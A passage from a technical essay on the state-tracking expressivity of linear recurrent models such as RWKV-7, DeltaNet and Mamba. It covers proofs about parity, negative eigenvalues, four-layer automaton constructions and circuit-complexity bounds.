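which is tilted from $e_1$ by $180/n$ degrees. Two reflections in a row rotate a vector by twice the angle between their directions, so each pair of tokens turns the row by $360/n$ degrees, and after $2n$ tokens it is back where it started.

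With $n=3$ the tilt is 60 degrees and the product of the two reflections is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by 120 degrees. The first two entries of the row change as follows:

| Position $t$ | Direction of $\hat\kappa$ | Row after the update | Its angle |
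|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | $(1,\ 0)$ | 0° |
| 2 | 0° | $(-1,\ 0)$ | 180° |
| 3 | 60° | $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$ | 120° |
| 4 | 0° | $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ | 60° |
| 5 | 60° | $(-0.5,\ -0.87)$ | 240° |
| 6 | 0° | $(0.5,\ -0.87)$ | 300° |
| 7 | 60° | $(1,\ 0)$ | 0° |

At positions 1, 3 and 5 the angles are 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the even positions fill the gaps.

RWKV-7 normalises each head's output right after the query is applied, which discards the output's size. Here the output has only one nonzero entry, so only that entry's sign survives. The lemma therefore uses $2n$ heads with identical states and queries at multiples of $180/n$ degrees. A head's sign is positive if its query lies within 90 degrees of the row. For $n=3$, the heads at 60, 120 and 180 degrees are positive at position 3, and each of the six positions has a different set of three positive heads. The MLP can look up the position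 from these signs. If $n$ is even, some positions share an angle (with $n=2$, positions 2 and 3 are both at 180 degrees), and the signal from the first layer distinguishes them.

Grazzi and colleagues give a closely related two-layer construction that adds a sequence of numbers modulo any $m$. Its first layer also tracks whether each position is odd or even, and its second layer uses both that parity and the token's value to choose each reflection. Counting positions is the special case in which every token is 1.

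### Why some factor has to be negative

The minus signs in these constructions are necessary. Sarrof and colleagues prove that a class of state-space models cannot compute parity on strings of every length if no gate can be negative. In these models, each entry of the state has its own gate, so that $h_t=g_th_{t-1}+b_t$, where $g_t$ and $b_t$ may be any smooth functions of the layer's input. The models can have any fixed number of layers, and their numbers can have unlimited digits before the point but only a fixed number after it.

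In the proof, the model reads a string of 1s. Every token in the first layer is the same, so $g$ and $b$ are constant. If $g<1$, the entry approaches $b/(1-g)$. With $g=0.5$ and $b=1$, it goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. Unless the entry stays constant, it grows linearly if $g=1$ and exponentially if $g>1$. Normalisation makes growing entries converge too, because the fastest-growing ones settle into fixed proportions and the others shrink towards zero relative to them. The layer's output therefore converges, and at finite precision it eventually stops changing. The second layer then also receives a constant input, so the same argument applies to it and to each layer above. The correct answer keeps alternating, so the model must eventually be wrong. The argument fails for $g=-1$, because with $b=1$ the entry alternates 1, 0, 1, 0.

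Because the string contains only 1s, the same proof shows that these models can't distinguish odd positions from even ones. This applies to Mamba, whose gates are always positive because they are exponentials, and to every other model Sarrof and colleagues surveyed that has input-dependent gates.

They also show that the regular languages such models can recognise are exactly the star-free ones. A star-free language can be described by a regular expression that uses only single symbols, concatenation and the logical operations *and*, *or* and *not*, without the star operator ("any number of repetitions of"). The repetitions of 01 form a star-free language, because a nonempty string belongs to it exactly when it begins with 0, ends with 1 and never contains 00 or 11. A classical theorem says that a regular language fails to be star-free exactly when recognising it requires counting modulo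 some number. Parity requires counting modulo 2, so it is not star-free.

Sarrof and colleagues show that non-negative gates suffice for star-free languages by breaking the automaton for such a language into a chain of simple ones, each of which stores only the last symbol it read from a certain set. One layer can run one of these simple automata by setting its gates to 0 to overwrite the stored symbol and to 1 to keep it. The proof of the converse repeats the convergence argument with a block of symbols in place of the single 1. When they trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols from 18 regular languages, it learned the 11 star-free ones and stayed accurate on strings of up to 100, but it did poorly on the other seven.

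Non-negative gates therefore don't prevent a model from looking up the last few tokens. With a gate of 1/4, for instance, the previous token can still be read from the state after the current one is added, and Sarrof and colleagues use this to recover the tokens in any fixed window. But the model can't use a table that also depends on the position modulo $m$, which the automaton proof requires.

### Counting past two

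Grazzi and colleagues extend the parity result to non-diagonal transition matrices, such as DeltaNet's. Their Theorem 1 says that a linear recurrent model with finite precision can compute parity at every length only if some layer has a transition matrix with a negative or non-real eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn, and a matrix that rotates a plane has non-real eigenvalues. DeltaNet's matrix $I-a_tk_t^{\top}k_t$ has the eigenvalue $1-a_t$ along the key and 1 in all other directions. With $a_t$ between 0 and 1, neither is negative, so DeltaNet fails the condition. Allowing $a_t$ up to 2 lets $1-a_t$ be negative, so DeltaNet can meet it.

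The proof again uses a string of 1s, so a single layer applies powers of one matrix $A$. The entries of $A^k$ are sums of terms of the form $c\binom{k}{j}\lambda^{k-j}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is real and non-negative, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates, and each entry either converges or grows past the largest number the format can hold, so the rounded state eventually stops changing. The proof multiplies the matrices exactly and rounds only the result, so it doesn't cover the model described earlier that computes parity through rounding.

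Negative eigenvalues alone let a model compute little more than parity. If all eigenvalues of $A$ are real, its even powers converge and so do its odd powers, so the first layer's output eventually alternates between at most two values. The second layer then receives an input with period 2 and repeatedly applies a product of two transition matrices. If that product also has only real eigenvalues, the second layer's output has a period that divides 4. After $L$ such layers the period divides $2^L$. Grazzi and colleagues use this argument to prove their Theorem 2, that a model can count modulo $m$, where $m$ is not a power of two, only if for some $i$ a product of $2^{i-1}$ transition matrices in the $i$th layer has a non-real eigenvalue.

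Lemma 6 meets this condition in its second layer. Each reflection has only the eigenvalues 1 and $-1$, but for $n=3$ the product of the two has the eigenvalues $-0.5\pm0.87i$. A model with real diagonal matrices can reach powers of two by stacking layers, each of which flips its sign half as often as the one below. A count modulo 1,024 would then take ten layers, whereas two layers of reflections can count modulo any even number. Rounding the buffer up to a power of two would therefore keep the depth independent of the text's length, but the depth would grow with the automaton, and four layers would no longer be enough for all of them. (Longer products of reflections can also carry out arbitrary permutations of the state.)

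### Flips that depend on the token

Counting positions is easier than counting the 1s in a mixed string, because every token should have the same effect. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2025) shows that one layer of S4D, an older state-space model whose transition is the same at every token, can count modulo $m$. The layer starts its state at the complex number 1 and multiplies it by $e^{2\pi i/m}$ at each token, which rotates it by $1/m$ of a full turn. The construction in Lemma 6 uses two layers to do the same.

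To compute the parity of a mixed string, the layer has to multiply by $-1$ at a 1 and by 1 at a 0, which a fixed transition can't do. Sarrof and colleagues prove that models with fixed transitions fail at parity even with complex gates, provided each gate's angle is a rational fraction of a turn. They choose $W$ so that every gate returns to its original angle after $W$ tokens, then feed the model repeated blocks of a 1 followed by $W-1$ zeros. Each new 1 arrives when the traces of earlier 1s point in their original directions, so the traces add up. The model's output at the end of each block settles, while the parity flips with each block.

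Khavari and colleagues prove that no stack of S4D and Mamba layers, both of which are diagonal, can compute parity with finite precision. An S4D layer can provide the rotation and a Mamba layer the dependence on the token, but at least in this combination, one layer would need both properties. The proof that uses a string of 1s doesn't cover such stacks, because an S4D layer can count along that string. Khavari and colleagues instead use inputs such as 010101…, in which every block contains an odd number of 1s. Over a whole block, non-negative gates multiply to another non-negative gate, so a Mamba layer's state at the ends of the blocks settles while the parity keeps flipping. When they trained a two-layer mixture on strings of length 8, it reached 100% accuracy at that length but fell to 50%, the level of guessing, on longer strings of up to 10,000 symbols. They leave non-diagonal models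 open. In RWKV-7, every layer computes its transition from its input and can have a negative eigenvalue, so the work doesn't need to be divided between layers.

A diagonal layer with complex gates that depend on the token would have both properties and could count the 1s modulo any number. Sarrof and colleagues showed that such layers can recognise every regular language known to be in TC0, but in 2024 they knew of no implemented model that used them. Mamba's developers had found no benefit from complex numbers in language modelling, and Sarrof and colleagues suggested revisiting the question for tasks with periodic states. *Mamba-3* (2026) has since added complex-valued state transitions to the Mamba family to improve expressivity.

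### From c = 2 to the released model

Lemmas 5 and 6 are not quite about the RWKV-7 that Peng and colleagues trained. They put a constant $c$ in front of the removal term,

$$A_t=\mathrm{diag}(w_t)-c\,\hat\kappa_t^{\top}(a_t\odot\hat\kappa_t),$$

and set $c=2$, with all fading factors $w_t$ and removal strengths $a_t$ equal to 1. The released models have $c=1$. The March 2025 paper argues that this makes no difference. Halving both $c$ and $w_t$ halves the whole transition matrix, so the state shrinks by half at each token, and the normalisation after each head discards its size anyway. New values can't end up on the wrong scale either, because the layers write nothing at the tokens where the proof needs $c=2$.

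But halving a fading factor of 1 gives 0.5, which is below the minimum of 0.545 in Appendix C of the same paper. Peng and colleagues chose this minimum to keep training stable. The step therefore needs a fading factor that the model can't produce.

The paper doesn't include the following calculation. With $c=1$, the closest approximation to a reflection has every fading factor close to 0.545 and the removal strengths close to 1. It multiplies the direction along $\hat\kappa$ by about $0.545-1=-0.455$ and all other directions by 0.545. The ratio of these two multipliers is about $-0.834$, compared with $-1$ for a true reflection. No other setting gets closer because the removal term can push only one eigenvalue below the smallest fading factor, and it can't push that one below $-0.455$.

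The sign in Lemma 5 is still preserved, because it is stored along a single direction and its size doesn't have to stay in proportion to anything else. Multiplying by $-0.455$ flips it just as multiplying by $-1$ does. With $c=2$ the entry is always 1 or $-1$, which needs a fixed number of bits, but now it shrinks at every token, so the number of bits its exponent needs grows logarithmically with the number of tokens. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this for their halved version. In the 16-bit format they used for training, the entry would fall below the smallest normal number, about $10^{-38}$, after about 110 tokens.

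Swaps fare worse, and the automaton proof depends on them. To swap two entries of a vector, a layer reverses their difference and keeps their sum. If the difference also shrinks relative to the sum, the entries drift together. After $k$ swaps of the same pair, starting from 1 and 0, their shares of the total are

$$\tfrac12\big(1+(-0.834)^k\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\big(1-(-0.834)^k\big).$$

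After one swap the shares are 0.08 and 0.92. After ten they are about 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 1 and 0, and after thirty they differ by only 0.004. Normalisation can't fix this because it rescales both entries by the same factor.

The rotation in Lemma 6 needs only a small correction. For $n=3$, two of these weaker reflections turn the row by an average of 119.7 degrees instead of 120. This error would add up to a whole position after roughly 440 tokens. Increasing the tilt from 60 to about 60.14 degrees brings the average to exactly 120 degrees. The row then follows a shrinking ellipse and returns to its starting direction every six tokens, and the signs of the six heads still identify the position.

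An exact swap is also possible within the model's limits if it can take two tokens:

- The first transition uses fading factors of 0.55 and removal strengths of 0.99 along the difference of the two entries. It multiplies the difference by $-0.44$ and everything else by 0.55.
- The second uses fading factors of 0.9 for the two entries and 0.72 for the rest, and removes 0.18 along the sum of the two. It multiplies the difference by 0.9 and everything else by 0.72.

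Together the two transitions multiply the difference by $-0.396$ and everything else by 0.396, which is a swap scaled by 0.396. A single layer that must carry out a new swap at every token cannot fit in the second transition. The construction in the four-layer proof works several tokens ahead, so longer blocks could make room for it.

A slightly different model would not need any of this. With $c=1.1$ the ratio can reach $-1$, and Appendix C proves that the eigenvalues stay between $-1$ and 1 for any $c$ up to about 1.545. Merrill and colleagues avoid the problem in their 2026 definition of RWKV-7, which has a free multiplier in place of $c$ and no lower limit on the fading factors. Peng and colleagues explain in a footnote that they restricted the released models to part of the range of negative eigenvalues because they had seen training become unstable. Grazzi and colleagues, who allowed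 DeltaNet the full range down to $-1$, report stable training with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

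## From lookup to any finite automaton in four layers

Given a position counter and a window of recent tokens, a fourth layer can run any finite automaton by choosing each of its transition matrices from a table. Before the proof, Peng and colleagues present a simpler case that needs only one layer and no table.

### Following five objects with one layer

The simpler case is the shell game with five objects, where every token swaps two of them. To swap entries $x$ and $y$ of a row vector, an RWKV-7 layer uses the removal key $\hat\kappa=(e_x-e_y)/\sqrt2$, with $c=2$ and all fading factors and removal strengths equal to 1. On these two entries the transition matrix is

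$$I-2\hat\kappa^{\top}\hat\kappa=\begin{pmatrix}1-1&0+1\\0+1&1-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and it leaves the other entries alone. A swap is therefore a reflection, and one token is enough to carry it out (Lemma 1).

The model in Lemma 2 has five heads, one for each object, and each head has a 5 × 5 state. At the start symbol, head $i$ writes a 1 in row $i$, column $i$, which records that object $i$ is in position $i$. It writes nothing after that, and each swap moves the 1 to another column if the object was in one of the two positions. If the text swaps 1 with 3, then 3 with 5, then 4 with 2, the 1 in the fifth head stays in column 5, moves to column 3 and stays there. At every token head $i$ applies the query $e_i$, which finds the 1 only if object $i$ is back in its original position. The MLP then checks all five heads. (Four would do, because if four objects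 are back in place, so is the fifth.)

The five states hold 125 numbers in total, and only five are nonzero at a time. Tracking swaps of five objects is NC1-complete, so one layer of RWKV-7 can solve an NC1-complete problem (Theorem 2).

### Why one correction per token is too few

This method works only because every token is a swap. Suppose a token moves three objects in a circle, from position 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Subtracting any diagonal matrix from this permutation matrix leaves a remainder of rank at least 2, but the layer can add only a correction of rank 1. For a circle of $n$ objects, the remainder has rank at least $n-1$.

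A more complex rule for reading the state doesn't help a head that uses only reflections to track three objects as each moves one place around a circle. *Complex KDA* (2026) proves that if such a head passes through finitely many matrices, any rule that reads the right permutation from them must preserve multiplication. The square of a token's matrix would then have to represent the square of its permutation. This is impossible here because applying the same reflection twice restores the state, but moving the objects twice doesn't restore their order.

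One remedy is to make several corrections per token. *DeltaProduct* (2025) describes a version of DeltaNet that does this. With $n_h$ reflections per token, one layer can follow any permutations of up to $n_h+1$ objects, since $n-1$ swaps are enough to produce any permutation of $n$ objects. The drawback is that the recurrence becomes $n_h$ times as long.

Peng and colleagues keep one correction per token and spread the work over a block of $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of states in the automaton. Each token maps every state to some state, and so does a block of tokens, so the whole block takes no more corrections than a single token would. Lemma 3 shows that $n$ corrections are enough. The layer can therefore keep up by making one correction per token, which it couldn't do if every token needed its own $n$ corrections.

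### An automaton that reads backwards

Because the proof's matrices have a single 1 in each column, the automaton reads the string backwards and must recognize the reversed strings of the language. The model still reads forwards, so it can't simply store the automaton's current state.

It stores a row vector $p$ instead, with one entry for each state. Entry $p_j$ is 1 if the automaton would accept when it starts in state $j$ and reads the text so far backwards. Before the first token, $p$ has a 1 at each accepting state. Let $\delta_\sigma(j)$ be the state that follows $j$ when the token is $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is the newest token, an automaton starting in $j$ reads it first, moves to $\delta_\sigma(j)$ and then reads the older text. The update is therefore

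$$p_j^{\text{new}}=p_{\delta_\sigma(j)}^{\text{old}} .$$

Each token rearranges the entries of $p$ and copies some of them over others. The start state's entry is the answer for the whole text.

The published formula puts the start-state vector on the left and the accepting-state vector on the right, but with column matrices they should be swapped. The error is harmless because the construction works for any pair of vectors.

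### Splitting a transition into swaps and copies

By Theorem 3, for every regular language there is a four-layer RWKV-7 model that recognises it. The proof requires writing each block's transition as a product of $n$ elementary matrices, each of which leaves $p$ unchanged, swaps two of its entries, or copies one entry over another.

Lemma 3 gives a greedy procedure for finding this product. The procedure represents the transition as a target list, with $\delta(j)$ in place $j$. It starts from the list $1,2,\dots,n$, which corresponds to the identity matrix, and turns it into the target list.

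1. As long as some place holds a number that is wrong there but belongs in another place, swap the contents of the two places. Both were wrong before, since all the numbers are still different, and at least one is right afterwards.
2. Once no such swap remains, every number that a wrong place needs is already in a place where it belongs. Copy it from there.
3. If fewer than $n$ steps were necessary, fill up with identity matrices.

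Every swap or copy corrects at least one place and spoils none, so $n$ steps are enough.

Only $n-1$ steps are needed if the copies come first. Each copy puts the required entry into a state whose own entry is no longer needed for any other state, and that state is then set aside. When no such state is left, the transition permutes the remaining states in cycles, and a cycle of $k$ states takes $k-1$ swaps. At least one cycle always remains, so the total is at most $n-1$. Blocks could therefore be one token shorter than in the published proof.

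### The copy step and the vector of removal strengths

By Lemma 4, one RWKV-7 transition can perform any of the three steps. Setting every removal strength to 0 gives the identity, and the swap is the reflection from the five-object game. The copy uses the same removal key as the swap, but a strength of 1 only in column $y$. On entries $x$ and $y$ the transition matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

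which turns $(p_x,p_y)$ into $(p_x,p_x)$. (The published lemma puts the strength in column $x$, which copies in the opposite direction.)

The proof needs a separate removal strength for each column because of this step. Peng and colleagues call these strengths a vector-valued in-context learning rate. DeltaNet has one strength $a$ for all columns, so its matrix $I-a\,k^{\top}k$ is symmetric, and entry $x$ affects entry $y$ as much as $y$ affects $x$. With the same key, full reflection swaps the two entries, and half that strength replaces both with their average. A copy has to change one entry and leave the other as it was, which a symmetric matrix can't do. The copy matrix has only the eigenvalues 0 and 1, so unlike the swap, it doesn't need a negative eigenvalue.

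### Working one block behind

Layers 1 and 2 compute the position modulo $2n$, and layer 3 keeps the last $2n$ tokens in its ring buffer. While the model reads one block, layer 4 applies the $n$ elementary matrices for the previous block, one per token. The first block has no previous block, so layer 4 writes the initial $p$ at the first token and uses identity matrices until the block ends.

Layer 3 can look up the right elementary matrix at each token because the last $2n$ tokens always include the whole previous block. The factorisation of each possible block is fixed in advance, and the position determines which factor to apply.

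At any given token, layer 4 still has to apply the rest of the previous block's matrices, and it hasn't started on the current block. A second lookup makes up for this. Suppose that the position is $i$ tokens into the current block, that $G_1,\dots,G_n$ are the factors of the previous block and that $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_i$ are the tokens of the current block so far. The missing part of the calculation is the column vector

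$$\hat\omega^{\top}=G_{i+1}\cdots G_n\,M_{\sigma_1}\cdots M_{\sigma_i}\,\omega^{\top},$$

where $\omega$ is now the one-hot vector for the start state. It depends only on the position and the last $2n$ tokens, so layer 3 can look it up too. Every matrix in the product has a single 1 in each column, so $\hat\omega$ is one-hot as well and simply picks out one entry of the current $p$. Layer 4 has $n$ heads with identical states and the queries $e_1,\dots,e_n$, which pass all of $p$ to the final MLP. The MLP then selects the entry that $\hat\omega$ marks. The model therefore has the correct answer at every token, even in the middle of a block.

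### A three-state example

An example is the language of strings over $\{a,b,r\}$ in which the number of $a$'s before the first $r$ is a multiple of 3. The automaton for the reversed strings has states 0, 1 and 2, and state 0 is both the start state and the only accepting state. An $a$ moves it from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0, a $b$ leaves the state unchanged, and an $r$ resets it to 0. Because the automaton reads the text backwards, its last reset is at the first $r$ of the text, and its final state is the number of $a$'s before that $r$, modulo 3.

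On $p=(p_0,p_1,p_2)$ the tokens act as follows:

- $a$ gives $(p_1,p_2,p_0)$
- $b$ gives $(p_0,p_1,p_2)$
- $r$ gives $(p_0,p_0,p_0)$

With three states, the blocks are three tokens long. Let the text be $a\,b\,a\;\,a\,r\,a\;\,b\,a$. The first block turns $p$ into $(p_2,p_0,p_1)$, which takes two swaps and an identity step. The second block contains a reset and turns $p$ into $(p_1,p_1,p_1)$, which takes two copies and an identity step.

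| Position | Token | Step in layer 4 | $p$ after the step | Entry to read | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | write the initial $p$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $p_1$ | no |
| 2 | $b$ | identity | $(1,0,0)$ | $p_1$ | no |
| 3 | $a$ | identity | $(1,0,0)$ | $p_2$ | no |
| 4 | $a$ | swap $p_0$ and $p_2$ | $(0,0,1)$ | $p_2$ | yes |
| 5 | $r$ | swap $p_1$ and $p_2$ | $(0,1,0)$ | $p_1$ | yes |
| 6 | $a$ | identity | $(0,1,0)$ | $p_1$ | yes |
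| 7 | $b$ | copy $p_1$ into $p_2$ | $(0,1,1)$ | $p_1$ | yes |
| 8 | $a$ | copy $p_1$ into $p_0$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $p_1$ | yes |

Position 4 shows why the second lookup is necessary. Three $a$'s have appeared, so the answer should be yes, but $p_0$, the entry of the start state, is 0. Layer 4 still has to swap $p_1$ and $p_2$ and then apply the newest $a$, which moves $p_1$ into $p_0$. Together, these steps move the 1 currently in $p_2$ into $p_0$.

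After position 8 all three entries are equal. No later token can change the answer, because the first $r$ has already fixed it.

### How large the table gets

The depth is always four, but the width of the MLP in layer 3 grows exponentially with the number of states. For $n$ states and an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ tokens, the table has $2n|\Sigma|^{2n}$ keys. The small example above needs 4,374 keys, not counting the shorter windows at the start of the text. Two symbols and five states need 10,240. Each MLP in the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 has exactly 10,240 hidden units, which would leave none for the 1,022 shorter windows. Using blocks of $n-1$ tokens would reduce the 10,240 keys to 2,048.

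With two symbols and 60 states, there are $2^{120}$ possible windows, or about $10^{36}$. Ordinary automata can be this large. For example, the even permutations of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce, form a group of 60 elements, and two of them generate the rest. An automaton that treats every arrangement as a separate state needs all 60 states.

Much of this size comes from how the proof represents the state. If layer 4 followed each of the five objects separately, as in the one-layer model, $n$ would be 5 and the same problem would need a table with 10,240 keys. If the tokens are plain swaps, one layer can solve the problem without a table. The general construction would start from an automaton with 120 states and ten tokens, and would need $10^{240}$ windows. Theorem 3 gives an upper limit on depth that holds for every automaton, but the width of its construction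 can be far greater than a particular automaton requires.

A model can also avoid the large table by using more layers, but its depth then grows with the complexity of the automaton. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) shows how to build every finite automaton as a chain of simpler parts, each of which either stores the last symbol it received or tracks a simple group. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that layers for these parts can be stacked to run the whole automaton. For a star-free language whose chain has $k$ parts, a DeltaNet model needs at most $k$ layers, and its removal strengths can stay between 0 and 1.

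### From automata to arithmetic

Merrill and colleagues extended the construction in 2026 from finite automata to weighted automata. A weighted automaton uses the same product, $\alpha M_{\sigma_1}\cdots M_{\sigma_T}\omega^{\top}$, but its matrices and vectors can contain any rational numbers. The result is a number, and the automaton accepts if it is positive. Two states are enough for a language that no finite automaton can recognise. With

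$$\alpha=(1,0),\quad M_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_b=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \omega=(0,1),$$

the second entry of the row vector goes up by 1 at each $a$ and down by 1 at each $b$, so the automaton accepts the strings with more $a$'s than $b$'s.

Swaps and copies can't produce such matrices, so Merrill and colleagues replace the copy with an overwrite, a more general step that replaces one entry $p_d$ with a weighted sum of the other entries, $\sum_i u_ip_i$, where $u_d=0$. A copy is an overwrite where $u$ contains a single 1. RWKV-7 can do an overwrite in one transition, with the unscaled removal key $e_d-u$ and a removal strength of 1 in column $d$ only. If the key has length 1, as it does in the released models, the multiplier in front of the removal term must be $1+|u|^2$, which is 2 for a copy and more for larger sums. The construction therefore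 relies on the free multiplier in the 2026 definition of RWKV-7.

Overwriting the entries of $p$ one after another would destroy values that later sums still need. The layer therefore keeps $n$ scratch entries beside the $n$ main ones. It computes the new vector in the scratch entries over $n$ steps, then copies it back over another $n$. Blocks are $2n$ tokens long, and the table needs the last $4n$ tokens. The schedule is otherwise the same, with a layer working one block behind and a lookup completing the calculation.

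An MLP can't multiply two numbers of unlimited size exactly, so it can't do the final readout for a weighted automaton. The looked-up vector $\hat\omega$ can be the query, since applying a query already multiplies it by the state. Merrill and colleagues' model outputs the automaton's value, but in the released RWKV-7, the normalisation after each head would discard the value's size and keep its sign, which is enough to accept or reject.

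Scratch entries also remove the need to read backwards, because overwrites can apply any matrix, including one with a single 1 in each row. This can save many states. For example, an automaton reading forwards can use 12 states to check whether the tenth bit of a string is a 1, but one reading backwards has to check the tenth bit from the end, which takes at least 1,024 states. For this language, the 2026 construction needs a window of 48 tokens, while the original needs 2,048.

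Theorem 5 applies the method to computing the product of a stream of 3 × 3 matrices with entries $-1$, 0 and 1, given as nine tokens per matrix. Layer 4 stores the nine entries of the product so far. Multiplying by a new matrix turns each entry into a weighted sum of three old ones, so nine overwrites are enough, one for each token. The state has two halves of nine entries. The layer reads from one half and writes to the other, then swaps their roles at the next matrix. This avoids copying the results back and reduces the window to 18 tokens. At the last token, nine readouts multiply in the final matrix. Deciding whether the top left entry of the product is positive is complete for PNC1, the class defined by log-depth arithmetic circuits.

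### DeltaNet without a copy step

In early 2025, *DeltaProduct* proved that two ordinary DeltaNet layers can track the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, but described the theoretical limit of stacking such layers as unknown. Merrill and colleagues went further, proving that four DeltaNet layers can simulate any weighted automaton, and therefore any finite automaton.

Each DeltaNet transition is symmetric, but a product of symmetric matrices need not be. Merrill and colleagues use three transitions to add one entry to another:

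$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&-\tfrac23\\-\tfrac23&-\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The keys are $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$, with strengths 2, 1/2 and 1/3. Starting from $(3,5)$, the pair becomes $(-13,-11)$, then $(-6.5,-11)$ and finally $(3,8)$. The first entry ends unchanged, and the second has increased by 3, the value of the first. If the second entry starts at 0, it ends as a copy of the first.

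To add a multiple of an entry, the layer copies it to a temporary entry in three steps, multiplies it by the required factor in one, adds it to its destination in three and clears the temporary entry in one. Applying an $n\times n$ matrix takes $n^2$ of these eight-step additions, and clearing and copying back bring the total to $8n^2+5n+1$ steps. The router in layers 1 to 3 works as in RWKV-7, but the window has to cover two blocks of this length. For five states and two symbols, the three constructions compare as follows:

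| Construction | Automata | Tokens per block | Window | Possible windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7, Peng and colleagues | Finite, read backwards | 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| RWKV-7, Merrill and colleagues | Weighted | 10 | 20 | About 1 million |
| DeltaNet, Merrill and colleagues | Weighted | 226 | 452 | About $10^{136}$ |

For the stream of 3 × 3 matrices, DeltaNet needs 694 steps to apply one 9 × 9 matrix. It therefore processes 78 input matrices (702 tokens) as one block, which leaves eight steps idle, and looks back 1,404 tokens.

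The three-step addition also needs stronger transitions than DeltaNet models normally have. These models scale their keys to length 1 and keep the strength at or below 2, so their eigenvalues stay between $-1$ and 1. The key $(1,1)$ has a squared length of 2, so the first transition has an effective strength of 4 and an eigenvalue of $-3$. No sequence of steps within the normal range can produce exact addition, because those transitions never make a vector longer and addition turns $(1,0)$ into the longer $(1,1)$. The benchmark paper on state tracking cites Merrill and colleagues' result for Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1, but this construction goes outside that range.

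Strengths in the normal range, between 0 and 2, are enough if only the sign of the result matters and the arithmetic is exact over the real numbers. Any $n\times n$ matrix, once scaled down so that it lengthens no vector, is a product of at most $n$ reflections, $n$ scalings of single entries and $n$ more reflections. This follows from the singular value decomposition, because $n$ reflections can produce any rotation or reflection in $n$ dimensions. DeltaNet can perform each of these steps within the normal range, so a block would take $3n$ tokens, or 15 for five states instead of 226. However, scaling the matrix down makes the state shrink with every block, and the reflections generally involve irrational numbers, so rounding errors could build up over a long text. Merrill and colleagues' longer sequence of steps uses only rational numbers and gives the exact value.

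## Why transformers and simple recurrences are thought unable to track every state

One layer of RWKV-7 can follow five objects through any number of swaps. Most theorists think that a transformer can't do this with any fixed number of layers, and neither can two well-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba. S4 uses the same transition matrix at every token. Mamba's matrices vary with the token but are always diagonal. The argument has four premises:

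1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision computes only functions in TC0.
2. So does a fixed-depth recurrent model whose transition matrices are all the same or all diagonal.
3. Tracking five objects is NC1-complete.
4. TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

If one of these models could track five objects at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which contradicts premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 are theorems, but premise 4 is a conjecture.

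### A transformer as a constant-depth circuit

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the bound on transformers in 2023 by converting the whole model into a circuit with majority gates. With logarithmic precision, a vector of fixed width takes $c\log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$, so it has only $n^c$ possible values. A circuit can therefore hold any function of one or two such vectors as a table with polynomially many rows. These functions include the MLP, the normalisation and the match between one query and one key. The circuit has a separate copy of each table for every position or pair of positions, and all the copies work in parallel.

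Only the weighted average in attention combines all $n$ positions. It requires a sum of the weighted values, a sum of the weights and a division. Majority gates can count the 1s in each binary column of the numbers, and a few more levels of gates combine the column counts into a total. Another lookup table can handle the division, because both totals have only about $\log n$ bits. Each layer therefore takes a fixed number of levels of gates, and so does any stack with a fixed number of layers. David Chiang has since extended the bound to polynomial precision, and Merrill and colleagues use that result in their 2026 paper on parallelism.

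Transformers are quick to train because each layer processes every position at once. This also limits their ability to track state, because the longest chain of dependent steps grows with the number of layers and not with the length of the text.

### Recurrences with a short cut

A linear recurrence doesn't have to be computed one token at a time, even though each state depends on the one before. It unrolls into a sum whose terms contain products of transition matrices, $A_{i+1}\cdots A_t$. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that the whole layer is in TC0 if constant-depth majority circuits can compute these products, because the other steps are sums and functions of single tokens, as in a transformer.

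If the matrices are diagonal, their product reduces to a separate product of numbers for each diagonal entry. Multiplying $n$ numbers in constant depth is harder than adding them. The standard method takes remainders modulo many small primes. For each prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so the circuit can add exponents instead of multiplying. Modulo 7, for example, $2=3^2$ and $5=3^5$, so their product is $3^7$, which leaves remainder 3, as does 10. The circuit then reconstructs the full product from its remainders.

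If the transition matrix is the same at every token, the product is a power $A^k$. Every power of a $d\times d$ matrix is a weighted sum of $I, A, \dots, A^{d-1}$, so the circuit only has to find $d$ weights, which it can also do in constant depth. The 2024 proof covers a third case, matrices of the form $W\,\mathrm{diag}(a_t)\,W^{-1}$ with the same $W$ at every token. Each adjacent $W^{-1}$ and $W$ cancel, leaving a product of diagonal matrices between the first $W$ and the last $W^{-1}$.

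In all three cases the transition matrices commute, meaning the order of multiplication makes no difference. The proof doesn't extend to RWKV-7 and DeltaNet, which can use matrices that don't commute.

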